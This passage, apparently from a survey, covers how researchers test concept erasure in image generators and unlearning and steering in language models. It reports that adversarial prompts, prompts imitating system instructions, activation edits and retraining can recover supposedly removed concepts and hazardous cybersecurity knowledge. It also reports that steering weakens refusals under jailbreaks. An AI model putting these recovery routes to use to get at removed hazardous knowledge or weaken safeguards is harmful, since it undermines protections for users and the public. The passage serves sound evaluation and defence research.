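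These pushes started at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, about six times the relative strength of 0.2 that Raj used to compare the effects of different directions. The developers reduced them only if the reply was incoherent. Such strong pushes make the model erratic. About a third of the replies they produced changed when the only difference was which other prompts the computer was processing at the same time.

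## Testing whether the target is gone

Researchers test whether an edit has removed a target concept by trying to make the edited generator produce it. The weakest test is a prompt that names the target. Harder tests use indirect descriptions, start from an image instead of text, or change the model's activations or weights. An edit can pass the easier tests and fail the harder ones. But the harder tests supply more information about the target, so if it appears, it is less clear how much of it came from the edited model.

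### Prompts that name the target

In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three weight edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE and Receler. Receler fine-tunes the model to withstand adversarial prompts, which are constructed to bring the target back. The targets were the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. For each class, the researchers combined five short prompts, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, with 30 starting noises to get 150 images. The table gives the percentage of images in which an object detector found the target.

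| Method | Prompts that name the target | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| ESD | 26.5 | 66.7 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 36.9 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 14.8 |

None of the methods removed the targets completely, even when the prompt simply named them. Some of the remaining detections may be mistakes, since a detector could confuse some CIFAR-10 classes, such as cars and trucks. But Shi and colleagues also found failures at this stage in about a fifth of the cases they considered, across six methods and 13 concepts.

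### What a clean sample proves

Even a test without a single detection leaves some room for the target. Suppose every image has the same probability p of showing it. The probability that n independent images all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest p that is compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this probability 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This upper bound is about 0.3% for 1,000 clean images and would be about 2% for 150, the number that Weng and colleagues generated per class. A single detection raises the bound. Lei and Yao found one flagged image among 139, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3.4%.

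A rate of 0.3% can still matter in a large service. It would mean 3,000 images of the target in every million, and a user who tried 200 times would have a 45% chance of getting at least one. A developer would need about three million images, all without the target, to show that the rate is below one in a million.

The calculation also assumes that the detector never misses the target. If it finds only 80% of occurrences, the bound for 1,000 clean images rises from 0.30% to 0.37%.

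More importantly, the bound applies only to the average over prompts like those in the test. Suppose one request in 1,000 contains a phrase that always produces the target. A random sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of missing that phrase, but anyone who discovers it can get the target every time. Generating more images from the same few prompts doesn't help, because five prompts with 30 starting noises each cover a good range of noises but hardly any variation in wording.

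### Indirect and adversarial prompts

A user can ask for a character without naming it, for example by describing its clothes and colours. Many of the I2P prompts already test this kind of indirect request for unsafe content. According to Shi and colleagues, EMMA, a 2026 benchmark, also covers implicit descriptions of erased concepts.

Adversarial prompts are a harder test because their wording may look nothing like an ordinary description. Weng and colleagues used prompts from Ring-A-Bell, a program other researchers had developed to produce them. With these prompts, the detection rate doubled for UCE and rose even more for ESD, but it did not change for Receler. Receler had been trained with adversarial prompts, so this test was close to the situation it was designed for. On ordinary prompts, Receler had looked only slightly better than UCE, so testing with those alone would have missed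 the main difference between them.

Language models show the same gap between ordinary and adversarial questions after unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which models appeared to have forgotten information when given standard tests, but not when given changed questions and strategic prompts. According to 何 (2026), in *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成*, the researchers used TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, to measure how often adversarial prompts retrieved the supposedly forgotten facts. The prompts succeeded 87.5% of the time without unlearning, and still succeeded between 72.8% and 84.3% of the time with four unlearning methods that fine-tune the model.

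Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice questions succeeded only 45–70% of the time. A test that used only multiple choice would have made the unlearning look much more complete. In seven languages other than English, the researchers retrieved facts in only 33 of 1,116 attempts. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because a model that learned the facts in English may never have been able to give them reliably in other languages.

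### Pictures and learned embeddings as inputs

Many image tools accept inputs other than text. Personalisation software can turn a few reference pictures into a learned embedding, a vector that works like a new word in the prompt. Image editors often use inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards to find starting noise from which the generator roughly reproduces a given picture. Both the embedding and the noise can represent a concept without the words that an edit was designed to block.

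Weng and colleagues found that existing methods largely failed on both. In the hardest settings, where the testers had the edited model's weights and the erasure method had not used adversarial training, the target appeared in more than 90% of images. The researchers also tested a weaker form of access, in which the testers found the input using a standard model and then used it on the edited one.

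Inversion results need careful interpretation because the starting noise already contains information about the picture. If someone inverts a photograph of an aeroplane and gets an aeroplane back, much of it may have come from the photograph. In principle, an unusual enough starting noise might make a generator reproduce almost anything.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tries to address this problem by also measuring how likely each starting noise is. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the starting noise is a vector of 16,384 random numbers, and its length is almost always close to 128. A vector of length 200 would practically never occur by chance, so getting the target from it would prove little. The paper reports that likely starting noises could still produce high-quality images of erased concepts, across many methods and categories, and concludes that those methods had not truly erased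 them.

Even if a noise that leads to the target has a likely length, users might not come across the target by accident, because such noises could be a tiny fraction of the many with about that length. The result is therefore better evidence that the model can still draw the concept than that it often will.

Weng and colleagues also propose a defence, IRECE, which uses the unedited model to find where the target is forming in an unfinished image and replaces that part with fresh noise. In the hardest inversion setting, IRECE reduced how often targets appeared by up to 40%. A service using it would have to run the unedited model alongside the edited one.

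### Avoiding a concept or losing the ability to draw it

An edit can stop a prompt from leading to the target, or it can make the model unable to draw the target at all. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call the first avoidance and the second destruction. The difference is easiest to see from the formula

log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x) + constant,

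where x is an image and c is a prompt. An image is a likely result for a prompt if it is a likely image in general, which is the first term, and if it fits the prompt, which is the second. Avoidance interferes with the second term. Destruction reduces the first, so the target becomes unlikely whatever the prompt is.

Suppose a generator draws a horse in 2% of the images it makes without a prompt. After an edit that only causes avoidance, the prompt "horse" might produce cows, but horses would still appear in about 2% of unprompted images. If the edit destroyed the concept, that figure would also fall to almost zero.

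Lu and colleagues used four kinds of test to tell the two apart:

- They gave the model visual context, so that it started from more than a text.
- They changed the path that an image takes through the denoising steps.
- They used a separate classifier to push the unfinished image towards the target.
- They examined what the edited model drew in place of the target.

They conclude that erasure methods can work by avoidance or by destruction, and that this explains otherwise puzzling differences in how the methods behave. An edit that relies on avoidance can leave most of the model intact but may fail when the request takes another form. Destruction should be more robust, but it is more likely to damage related abilities.

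How a method works gives some indication of which kind of edit to expect. UCE changes only how the model processes the prompt, and ESD trains the model to respond differently to the target's name, so both may mainly cause avoidance. Their poor results with inputs other than text are consistent with this. ESD-u is harder to predict because it changes weights outside cross-attention, which are involved in drawing any image. Runtime edits can't destroy an ability, however well they block it, because they don't change the weights.

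### SAE-Audit

SAE-Audit (Shi and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether changing an edited model's activations can bring back a removed concept. The test leaves the prompts and weights unchanged, but it requires access to both the original and edited models.

The researchers tested six weight edits on Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD-u and five that had changed only the cross-attention weights (ESD-x, UCE, SPEED, MACE and SDErasure). They used 13 concepts: four objects, four artistic styles, four characters and logos, and nudity. For each concept, they wrote prompts for five kinds of scene, such as a street or a close-up portrait. They used three kinds to design the intervention, one to choose its strength and one for the final test. The final test reused the same starting noises, so only its scenes were new.

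An image counted only if the original model had drawn the target and the edited model had not. The original model also had to omit the target when a neutral word replaced the target's name in the prompt, for example "dog" instead of "cat". Of the 78 combinations of method and concept, 67 had enough usable images.

The researchers then used sparse autoencoders to find 30 features that responded to the target in the original model but much less in the edited one. They combined the directions of these features and added the same result to the edited model's activations for every prompt and every part of the image. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random features and the detector's scores were significantly higher.

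The table gives the percentage of final test images in which the detector found the target. The researchers tried two ways of choosing which layers to change, and the table shows the better result for each combination. The last column gives the highest result for the random features across all the methods. A dash means there were too few usable images.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure | Random features, highest |
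|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 | 6 |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 | 44 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 | 8 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 | 9 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – | 6 |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 | 14 |
| Van Gogh | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kirchner | 5 | 0 | 6 | – | 6 | 15 | 0 |
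| Stormtrooper | 78 | 50 | 35 | – | 31 | – | 0 |
| Spider-Man | 24 | 4 | 55 | – | 3 | 33 | 5 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| ASICS logo | 9 | 0 | 27 | – | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Objects and nudity came back in 26 of 28 combinations. The two exceptions were cats and fire hydrants after ESD-u. Styles, characters and logos came back in only 14 of 39. Seurat's style and Stormtroopers came back with every method tested, while Monet's style never did.

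### What a recovered image shows

The percentages in the table are probably too high, because the researchers selected the better of two results for each combination and had already looked at some test images when they made choices about the method. They therefore call the table exploratory. For cats after UCE, they also fixed the intervention in advance and tested it on fresh images. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the table. It found none with the random features, so the intervention still had an effect, but it fell short of the 20 points required to count as recovery.

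In some images, the detector also responded to only part of the target. Shi and colleagues describe images with cat fur but no cat. The bicycle prompts all asked for a person with a bicycle. When the researchers used the same detector to look for people, it found one in at least 99% of images from both the original and the edited models. After the intervention, it still found a person in 98% of images with one way of choosing the layers, but in only 1% with the other, because repeated bicycle frames had filled the picture. The Seurat images mostly kept the requested scene, but two further checks suggested that the detector might have been responding to dots of paint in general rather than to Seurat's own style.

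Shi and colleagues checked whether each image kept the requested scene by comparing it with those from the original and edited models. By this measure, 31 of the 40 recovered combinations also kept the scene. Three people then looked for cats in a sample of the images made after UCE. They found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images with the intervention and in 1 of 20 with the random features. The whole concept can therefore be recovered, but using the detector alone overstates how often this happens.

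The low figures for styles don't show that the edits had destroyed them, because one kind of intervention may recover a concept when another fails. In a comparison that used one of the two ways of choosing layers, the researchers also tested a direction computed as the plain difference between average activations. It brought styles back in 37% of images, compared with 24% for SAE-Audit's features, and revived the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner. For objects, the difference recovered only 20%, compared with 68% for SAE-Audit's features.

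The audit's results for ESD-u depended heavily on the choice of layers. One way of choosing them recovered nothing from any model edited with ESD-u, while the other recovered bicycles, trucks, Seurat's style, Stormtroopers and nudity. A developer who had tried only the first would have greatly overestimated how thoroughly ESD-u removed its targets.

The main difficulty with SAE-Audit is that the direction it adds comes from the original model and carries information about the target. Shi and colleagues found that adding this direction could make the target appear even when the prompt did not ask for it. The audit therefore shows that the edited model can turn the direction into something like a cat. It doesn't show whether the model would produce the direction by itself, or how much information about cats the model still contains.

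However, the direction is the same in every part of the image, so it contains no outline, and the edited model must provide the cat's shape and position. A model that can still draw dogs might provide much of that without having kept anything specific to cats. It would help to try the same direction on a generator that had never seen a cat, but a generator trained separately would represent concepts along different directions.

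There is little evidence yet about newer generators. In a small trial, the researchers tested a version of FLUX.1-schnell from which Zhang and colleagues' closed-form method had removed the English springer, a breed of dog. The detector found the dog in 11 of 48 images with the intervention and in 8 of 48 with random features, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Whether retraining brings a concept back

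Someone who has the model's weights can also retrain it. According to Shi and colleagues, work by Ping Liu and Chi Zhang (2025) suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning can restore erased concepts. Weng and colleagues cite a separate study in which a few example images were enough to restore a concept.

Retraining can also help test whether the target is gone. If an edited model relearns a concept from far fewer pictures than a model without that concept would need, it has probably kept some useful information about it. Relearning alone doesn't show this, because even a model that had never seen a cat could learn to draw one from enough pictures.

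Researchers can test whether a language model kept a fact through unlearning or was taught it again afterward. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press report, describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other removed facts that could not be worked out from the first group. Accuracy on these facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the retraining had not supplied those answers, the models must have kept them. A similar test for image models could retrain an edited model on pictures of some erased characters and check whether other erased characters also return.

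Knowledge may survive partly because edits leave some of the model unchanged. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suggest in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that many weight edits overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector before the rest of the model processes it. They note that adversarial prompts or further training can often recover knowledge that these edits were meant to remove.

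### Hidden knowledge in language models

Most unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested in November 2026 appeared to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. Their study, part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, examined publicly available models that other developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

The benchmark has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, according to 新智元. In the usual test, the model chooses a letter from A to D, and after unlearning some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

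This test is more convincing than adding directions or retraining because it doesn't change the model or give it any information beyond the question and the possible answers. It may still overestimate how much knowledge remains. A model that doesn't know the subject might rank some correct answers first because they are worded more naturally than the others, and random guessing would also put the correct answer first about a quarter of the time.

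新智元 reports that the methods hid knowledge in two main ways. In some models, including those that did best on the usual test, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this mechanism to a backdoor, in which a particular kind of input triggers a hidden response. If it works like one, it might fail on questions unlike the text used for unlearning.

In other models, the correct answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppressed it. Unlearning had strengthened, usually by a factor of 3 to 50, a group of neurons that were active on all kinds of text.

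The researchers also tested whether reversing such changes brought the answers back. In some models, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some correct answers first again. For two methods, cancelling a single shift in the activations raised the share of questions whose correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One shift applied to every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so most of those answers must still have been in the model. This is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than SAE-Audit provides for images, because the direction added there was specific to the concept that came back.

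## Measuring what else the edit changed

Researchers usually check an edit for side effects with an average score over thousands of ordinary images. This score is enough to detect a model that has collapsed, but it may barely change when a model can no longer draw tigers or puts colours on the wrong objects. Several recent benchmarks test for these narrower faults.

### Concepts above, below and beside the target

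*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, which arranges concepts in a tree. The top level has 11 broad groups, such as vehicles and furniture. The next level has 79 everyday objects, and each object branches into versions with a size, a colour and a material, such as "small red wooden car". Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, so every object has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts, for a total of 5,056. An edit that erases "car" should also erase red cars, which are below it in the tree, but leave buses.

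The benchmark measures three kinds of failure:

- The edit affects neighbouring concepts wrongly, by leaving variants of the target or damaging concepts it should keep.
- A user gets round the edit by asking for a narrower concept, such as "car" after the developer has erased "vehicle".
- An attribute of the erased object turns up on another object in the picture.

Saha and colleagues tested six methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including AdvUnlearn, which fine-tunes the model against adversarial prompts. They generated four images per prompt and checked the images with CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures. The table gives CLIP's percentages, and those from the other three models were similar.

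| Method | Target or its variants still present | Other concepts present when requested | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

Every method lost at least a quarter of the other concepts, and the losses were greatest for concepts close to the target. After erasing "blue couch", for example, none of the models could draw a blue chair. SPM did worst in all three columns, so more damage did not mean better removal. In Wu and colleagues' nudity test, SPM had barely changed ordinary images, but it had also removed almost nothing.

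Nearly all the prompts include an attribute, so a chair in the wrong colour may count as a missing blue chair. Some of the loss in the middle column may therefore come from wrong colours and materials rather than missing objects.

Prompts for a narrower concept usually defeated the edit. With "vehicle" erased, between 91.6% and 95.4% of the images for prompts such as "car" and "red car" still showed a vehicle, compared with 95.7% before the edit. In seven of the 11 groups, at least 81% of images still showed the erased concept under every method. The lowest figures, 57% to 62%, were for indoor objects. This incomplete erasure also affects precision, because a developer who responds by erasing every kind of vehicle risks changing many more neighbouring concepts. Saha and colleagues found that erasing an object's variants one after another removed the object more thoroughly than erasing them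 all at once.

The test for misplaced attributes used prompts with two objects, such as a wooden bench and a bird. In the unedited model's images, the attribute appeared on the wrong object 35% of the time. After the edits, this rose to between 52% and 61%. Maps of the cross-attention layers suggest that when the bench disappears, the word "wooden", which is still in the prompt, makes the bird wooden instead.

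### Look-alikes, artists and pairs

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) presents EraseBench, a benchmark that focuses on concepts an edit is likely to confuse with its target. It covers more than 100 concepts and four kinds of relation: objects that look alike (cat and tiger), artists with similar styles (Van Gogh and Cézanne), members of one category (goldfish and koi), and things people often mention together (sun and moon). The researchers erased one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted the model for related ones, and used CLIP to check whether they appeared.

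The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. The first column covers erased objects, so its percentages should be low. The other columns cover concepts the edit should have kept.

| Method | Erased objects | Look-alike objects | Similar artists | Same category | Common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 92.1 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 87.5 | 86.1 |
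| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 60.1 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 36.7 | 57.5 |

UCE kept nearly all the related concepts but left almost half of the erased objects recognisable. Receler removed the most but lost two thirds of the similar artists. Methods that erased more did not always do more damage, though. Receler and ESD did equal damage to look-alike objects, but ESD left three times as many of the erased objects recognisable.

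An image can match much of its prompt and still lack the main subject. After using MACE to erase "cat", Amara and colleagues prompted the model for a tiger on a rocky outcrop, with mountains and a blue sky. The image showed the mountains and sky but no tiger. They scored such images by having a language model write questions about the prompt and answer them from the image. This image passed three of the six questions, and the three it failed were all about the tiger.

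Images of concepts that survive the edit may also look worse. Amara and colleagues scored visible faults in the related images using a model trained on human ratings, where a higher score means fewer faults. Erasing "cat" with UCE lowered the score from 87.7 to 72.4, even though UCE was the best method at keeping related concepts recognisable. In the first version of the study, *EraseBench* (2025), 11 people compared 50 pairs of images of concepts that UCE should have left alone. They preferred the unedited model's image for quality in 74.2% of their answers and thought it had fewer distortions in 68.2%.

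Listing related concepts as ones to retain helped only partly. When the researchers erased "cat" and listed tigers and panthers to keep, images of those animals improved but stayed below their original quality. As the list of similar animals grew, the model gradually began generating cats again. RASteer removes only part of a shared direction because of the same conflict. Listing unrelated things to keep, such as houses and boats, didn't help. Erasing a concept together with its synonyms produced fewer faults in related images than erasing it alone.

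### Colours, positions and counts

An edit can also damage images generated from prompts unrelated to its target. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (*Erasure or Erosion?*, 2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 17 versions of 16 methods, then asked for scenes such as "a green banana and a brown dog". Such prompts test composition, which means giving each object its own attributes, placing objects correctly and drawing the right number of them.

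The table shows some of the methods. "Removed" is the percentage of 200 I2P prompts on which the edit succeeded. The next three columns are scores from T2I-CompBench++, a composition benchmark, where higher is better. FID measures distance from real photographs, so lower is better.

| Method | Removed | Colour | Position | Counting | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 17.87 |
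| SPM | 59.0 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100 | 0.326 | 0.104 | 0.436 | 18.49 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 18.82 |
| ADV | 100 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 22.97 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 73.11 |

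Position scores fell most. The median change across all 17 versions was a fall of 31%, compared with 15% for colour and 5% for counting. Shape scores rose slightly. The median is a fairer summary than the mean because EraseDiff and two other methods nearly destroyed the model.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong removal often harms composition, and four of the six versions that removed nudity from every prompt did serious damage. But ResAlign-u also removed it from every prompt, and its average benchmark score fell by only 2.8%. ACE failed on one of 200 prompts and its average did not change, although its position score fell by almost a third. MACE removed less nudity than either and damaged composition much more. How a method removes the target therefore seems to matter at least as much as how thoroughly.

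UCE also did well here, averaging slightly higher than the unedited model, although it had altered ordinary images more than any other method in Wu and colleagues' comparison. The two results are compatible, since an edited model can produce very different pictures that follow their prompts just as well. The teams may also have used different settings.

Testing one object at a time would have missed most of the damage. On a second benchmark, GenEval, ADV drew a single requested object in 93.1% of images, about the same as the unedited model's 92.5%. When the prompt named two objects, ADV succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 35.1% for the unedited model. GenEval's own test of positions is less informative because the unedited model passed it only 3.3% of the time. UCE's relative drop of 38.5% on that test was from 3.3% to 2.0%.

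The low baseline for two objects also makes the SEE benchmark's figures for misplaced attributes harder to interpret. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 often leaves out one of two objects, erasing the bench may make the bird appear more often. Wooden birds would then become more common even if each bird were no more likely to be wooden. Counting only the images that contain a bird would show whether birds had become more likely to be wooden.

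Komaei Koma and colleagues also rewrote each of the 200 unsafe prompts without the nudity, for example changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering model then checked whether the images matched the rewritten prompts. The score fell from 0.273 to 0.268 with UCE, to 0.173 with MACE and to 0.097 with ADV. With ResAlign-s, a version of ResAlign that prioritizes safety, it fell to 0.160, although the average on the composition benchmark had dropped by only 5.7%. The damage from ResAlign-s was therefore concentrated in pictures close to the target, here mostly pictures of people.

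To protect composition during the edit itself, *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026) adjusts the text vectors during the early denoising steps, when the layout is still forming, so that each remaining adjective stays attached to its noun.

### Why an average score can miss the damage

ADV halved the counting score and cut the colour score by more than half, but its FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48. Another method, EAP, cut the position score by 40%, while its FID improved to 17.46.

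FID does not depend on which prompt produced which image, as *Likelihood-Based Text-to-Image Evaluation with Patch-Level Perceptual and Semantic Credit Assignment* (2023) points out. If a model generated 10,000 good images and they were shuffled so that every prompt got another prompt's image, the mean and covariance of the image vectors would stay the same, and so would the FID. *Text-Free Learning of a Natural Language Interface for Pretrained Face Generators* (2022) reports that, in practice, methods that ignored the text still achieved a low FID.

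Averaging also hides damage to rare subjects. Suppose an edit ruins every tiger, and tigers appear in 10 of 10,000 test images. FID between the two models' images can't be larger than the average squared distance that the image vectors move. If each tiger's vector moves by 10 and the rest stay where they were, the FID is at most

(10 × 10²) / 10,000 = 0.1.

No one would notice a difference of 0.1 among scores of about 18, yet the model can no longer draw a tiger.

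Most researchers test for unintended changes with prompts from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) notes that most COCO concepts are only weakly related to the erased one. The prompts therefore rarely cover the concepts that the edit is most likely to change by accident.

FID can also change for reasons unrelated to quality. Its vectors come from a network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) lowered FID substantially without improving the images, just by matching the mix of classes in the two sets. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that FID can be misleading for subjects unlike those in ImageNet, such as human faces. This is a particular problem when evaluating edits against nudity, which mainly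 affect pictures of people.

The CLIP score does depend on the prompt, so it is more sensitive to this kind of damage, and it fell by 23% with ADV. It also shows when a method has ruined the images altogether. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, SAeUron removed every target, but the CLIP score for other prompts fell from 25.75 to 14.07. Finer errors affect the score less. With MACE, the position score fell by more than half, but the CLIP score fell by only 8%.

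Reporting results separately for each retained concept avoids much of the averaging, so a large change in one concept is easier to see. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* does this after erasing Snoopy, giving separate FIDs for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. These scores still cover only the concepts the researchers thought to test.

### Side effects of steering a language model

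Steering a language model towards one behaviour usually changes many others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 67 behaviours in three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include giving short answers, showing empathy and recognising harmful intent.

For each behaviour, the researchers computed a direction from average activations and checked that steering along it changed that behaviour. It did for 52 behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They then steered at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text fluent, on 96 prompts that included coding problems, complaints and vague requests. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers measured each side effect as the change in a behaviour's score from the lowest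 strength to the highest.

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects came from the content of the directions.

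A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models, so the 22 to 33 effects are not all separate problems. The pattern ranged from terse replies to replies that showed more initiative and contained more examples and explanation. Steering for concise answers is therefore likely to weaken several related behaviours together. Length alone explains at most 19% of the variation. However, about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed the main pattern, including most of the effects on safety-related behaviours in the Gemma models.

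The scores depend on the judge. A second language model ranked the replies in nearly the same order, but a human rater agreed closely with the judge on only four of 15 behaviours. The results are better evidence that side effects are common than of any one effect's exact size.

### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues found, as Raj did, that the similarity between two steering directions only weakly predicts whether they have similar effects, although people often use it as a shortcut. Even the best similarity measure for each model explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

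Similarity can't fully predict side effects because it is the same in both directions, while side effects often are not. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model more open about its uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. For these pairs, a forecast based only on similarity must get one of the signs wrong.

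Ong and colleagues forecast the effects from ordinary text, without steering the model:

1. They train a probe for each behaviour, a vector r whose dot product with a later layer's activation predicts the judge's score for that behaviour.
2. They fit a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activation from the activation at the layer where steering would take place.
3. For a steering direction v, they compute Wv · r. A positive result means that steering should strengthen the behaviour, and a negative one that it should weaken it.

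Suppose v = (1, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 0.6, which suggests steering will strengthen the behaviour. But if the layers in between turn v into Wv = (0.5, −1), the forecast is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so the behaviour should weaken. The method can also forecast one effect of steering behaviour A on B and a different effect of steering B on A, because it represents the steered behaviour by v and the affected one by r.

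The forecasts needed 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full measurements. For the tenth of effects that the method predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign.

Plain similarity did almost as well on signs, with 66% to 75%, and the difference was too small to be statistically clear. The new method was better at ranking the behaviours a direction would affect. For a direction it had not seen, its ranking had a correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured one, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for similarity. Repeating the measurements would give a correlation of about 0.83 to 0.91.

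A forecast can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the tests. The forecast flagged only about a fifth of the largest effects. A simple list of the behaviours that steering usually disturbs most was better at finding large effects, but making one requires measurements from other steering directions.

### Keeping the refusals that are needed

The most important side effects of a safety edit are often changes in the behaviour closest to its target. Language models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. A developer can steer the model away from these refusals, but it should still refuse harmful requests.

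In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé divide specificity, their term for precision, into three parts. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives, in this case refusing when the model should. Robust specificity means that this behaviour also survives unusual conditions, such as jailbreaks. They measure each as the change in a score when steering is applied. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, two had tested related behaviour and none had tested it under attack.

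Most of the five steering methods tested on four open models, with 2 to 8 billion weights, reduced needless refusals. The 3-billion-weight Llama model, for example, answered 68% of the harmless requests that looked suspicious before steering and up to 100% afterwards. Fluency and test scores mostly stayed the same. The models also kept most of the needed refusals, although three of the methods made that Llama model 7 to 8 percentage points less safe on openly harmful requests.

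The safeguards weakened on all four models when harmful requests came with jailbreaks, even though the researchers had included needed refusals among the examples used to compute the directions. They attribute this to jailbreaks making the activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones, so a direction that encourages the model to answer harmless requests affects both. A developer who checked only ordinary harmful requests would have approved most of these edits.

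*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering models for purposes unrelated to safety, such as producing answers in a fixed data format, also weakened their safeguards.

### Measurements that would show the damage

A developer should run each of these tests on the unedited model too, with the same prompts and, for images, the same starting noise.

- Recognition of look-alikes, similar styles, members of the same category and common pairs, reported for each concept separately, as in the EraseBench study by Amara and colleagues.
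- Side-by-side comparisons by people of images that the edit should not have changed, which revealed distortions in the same study even where CLIP still recognised the concept.
- The share of two-object images in which an attribute of the erased object appears on the other one, as Saha and colleagues measured it, but counted only where the other object is present.
- Colour, position and counting scores on prompts unrelated to the target, from Komaei Koma and colleagues, given as absolute values so that a fall from 3% to 2% doesn't look like a disaster.
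- The match between images and harmless rewrites of unsafe prompts, also from Komaei Koma and colleagues, which exposed damage to pictures of people that FID had missed.
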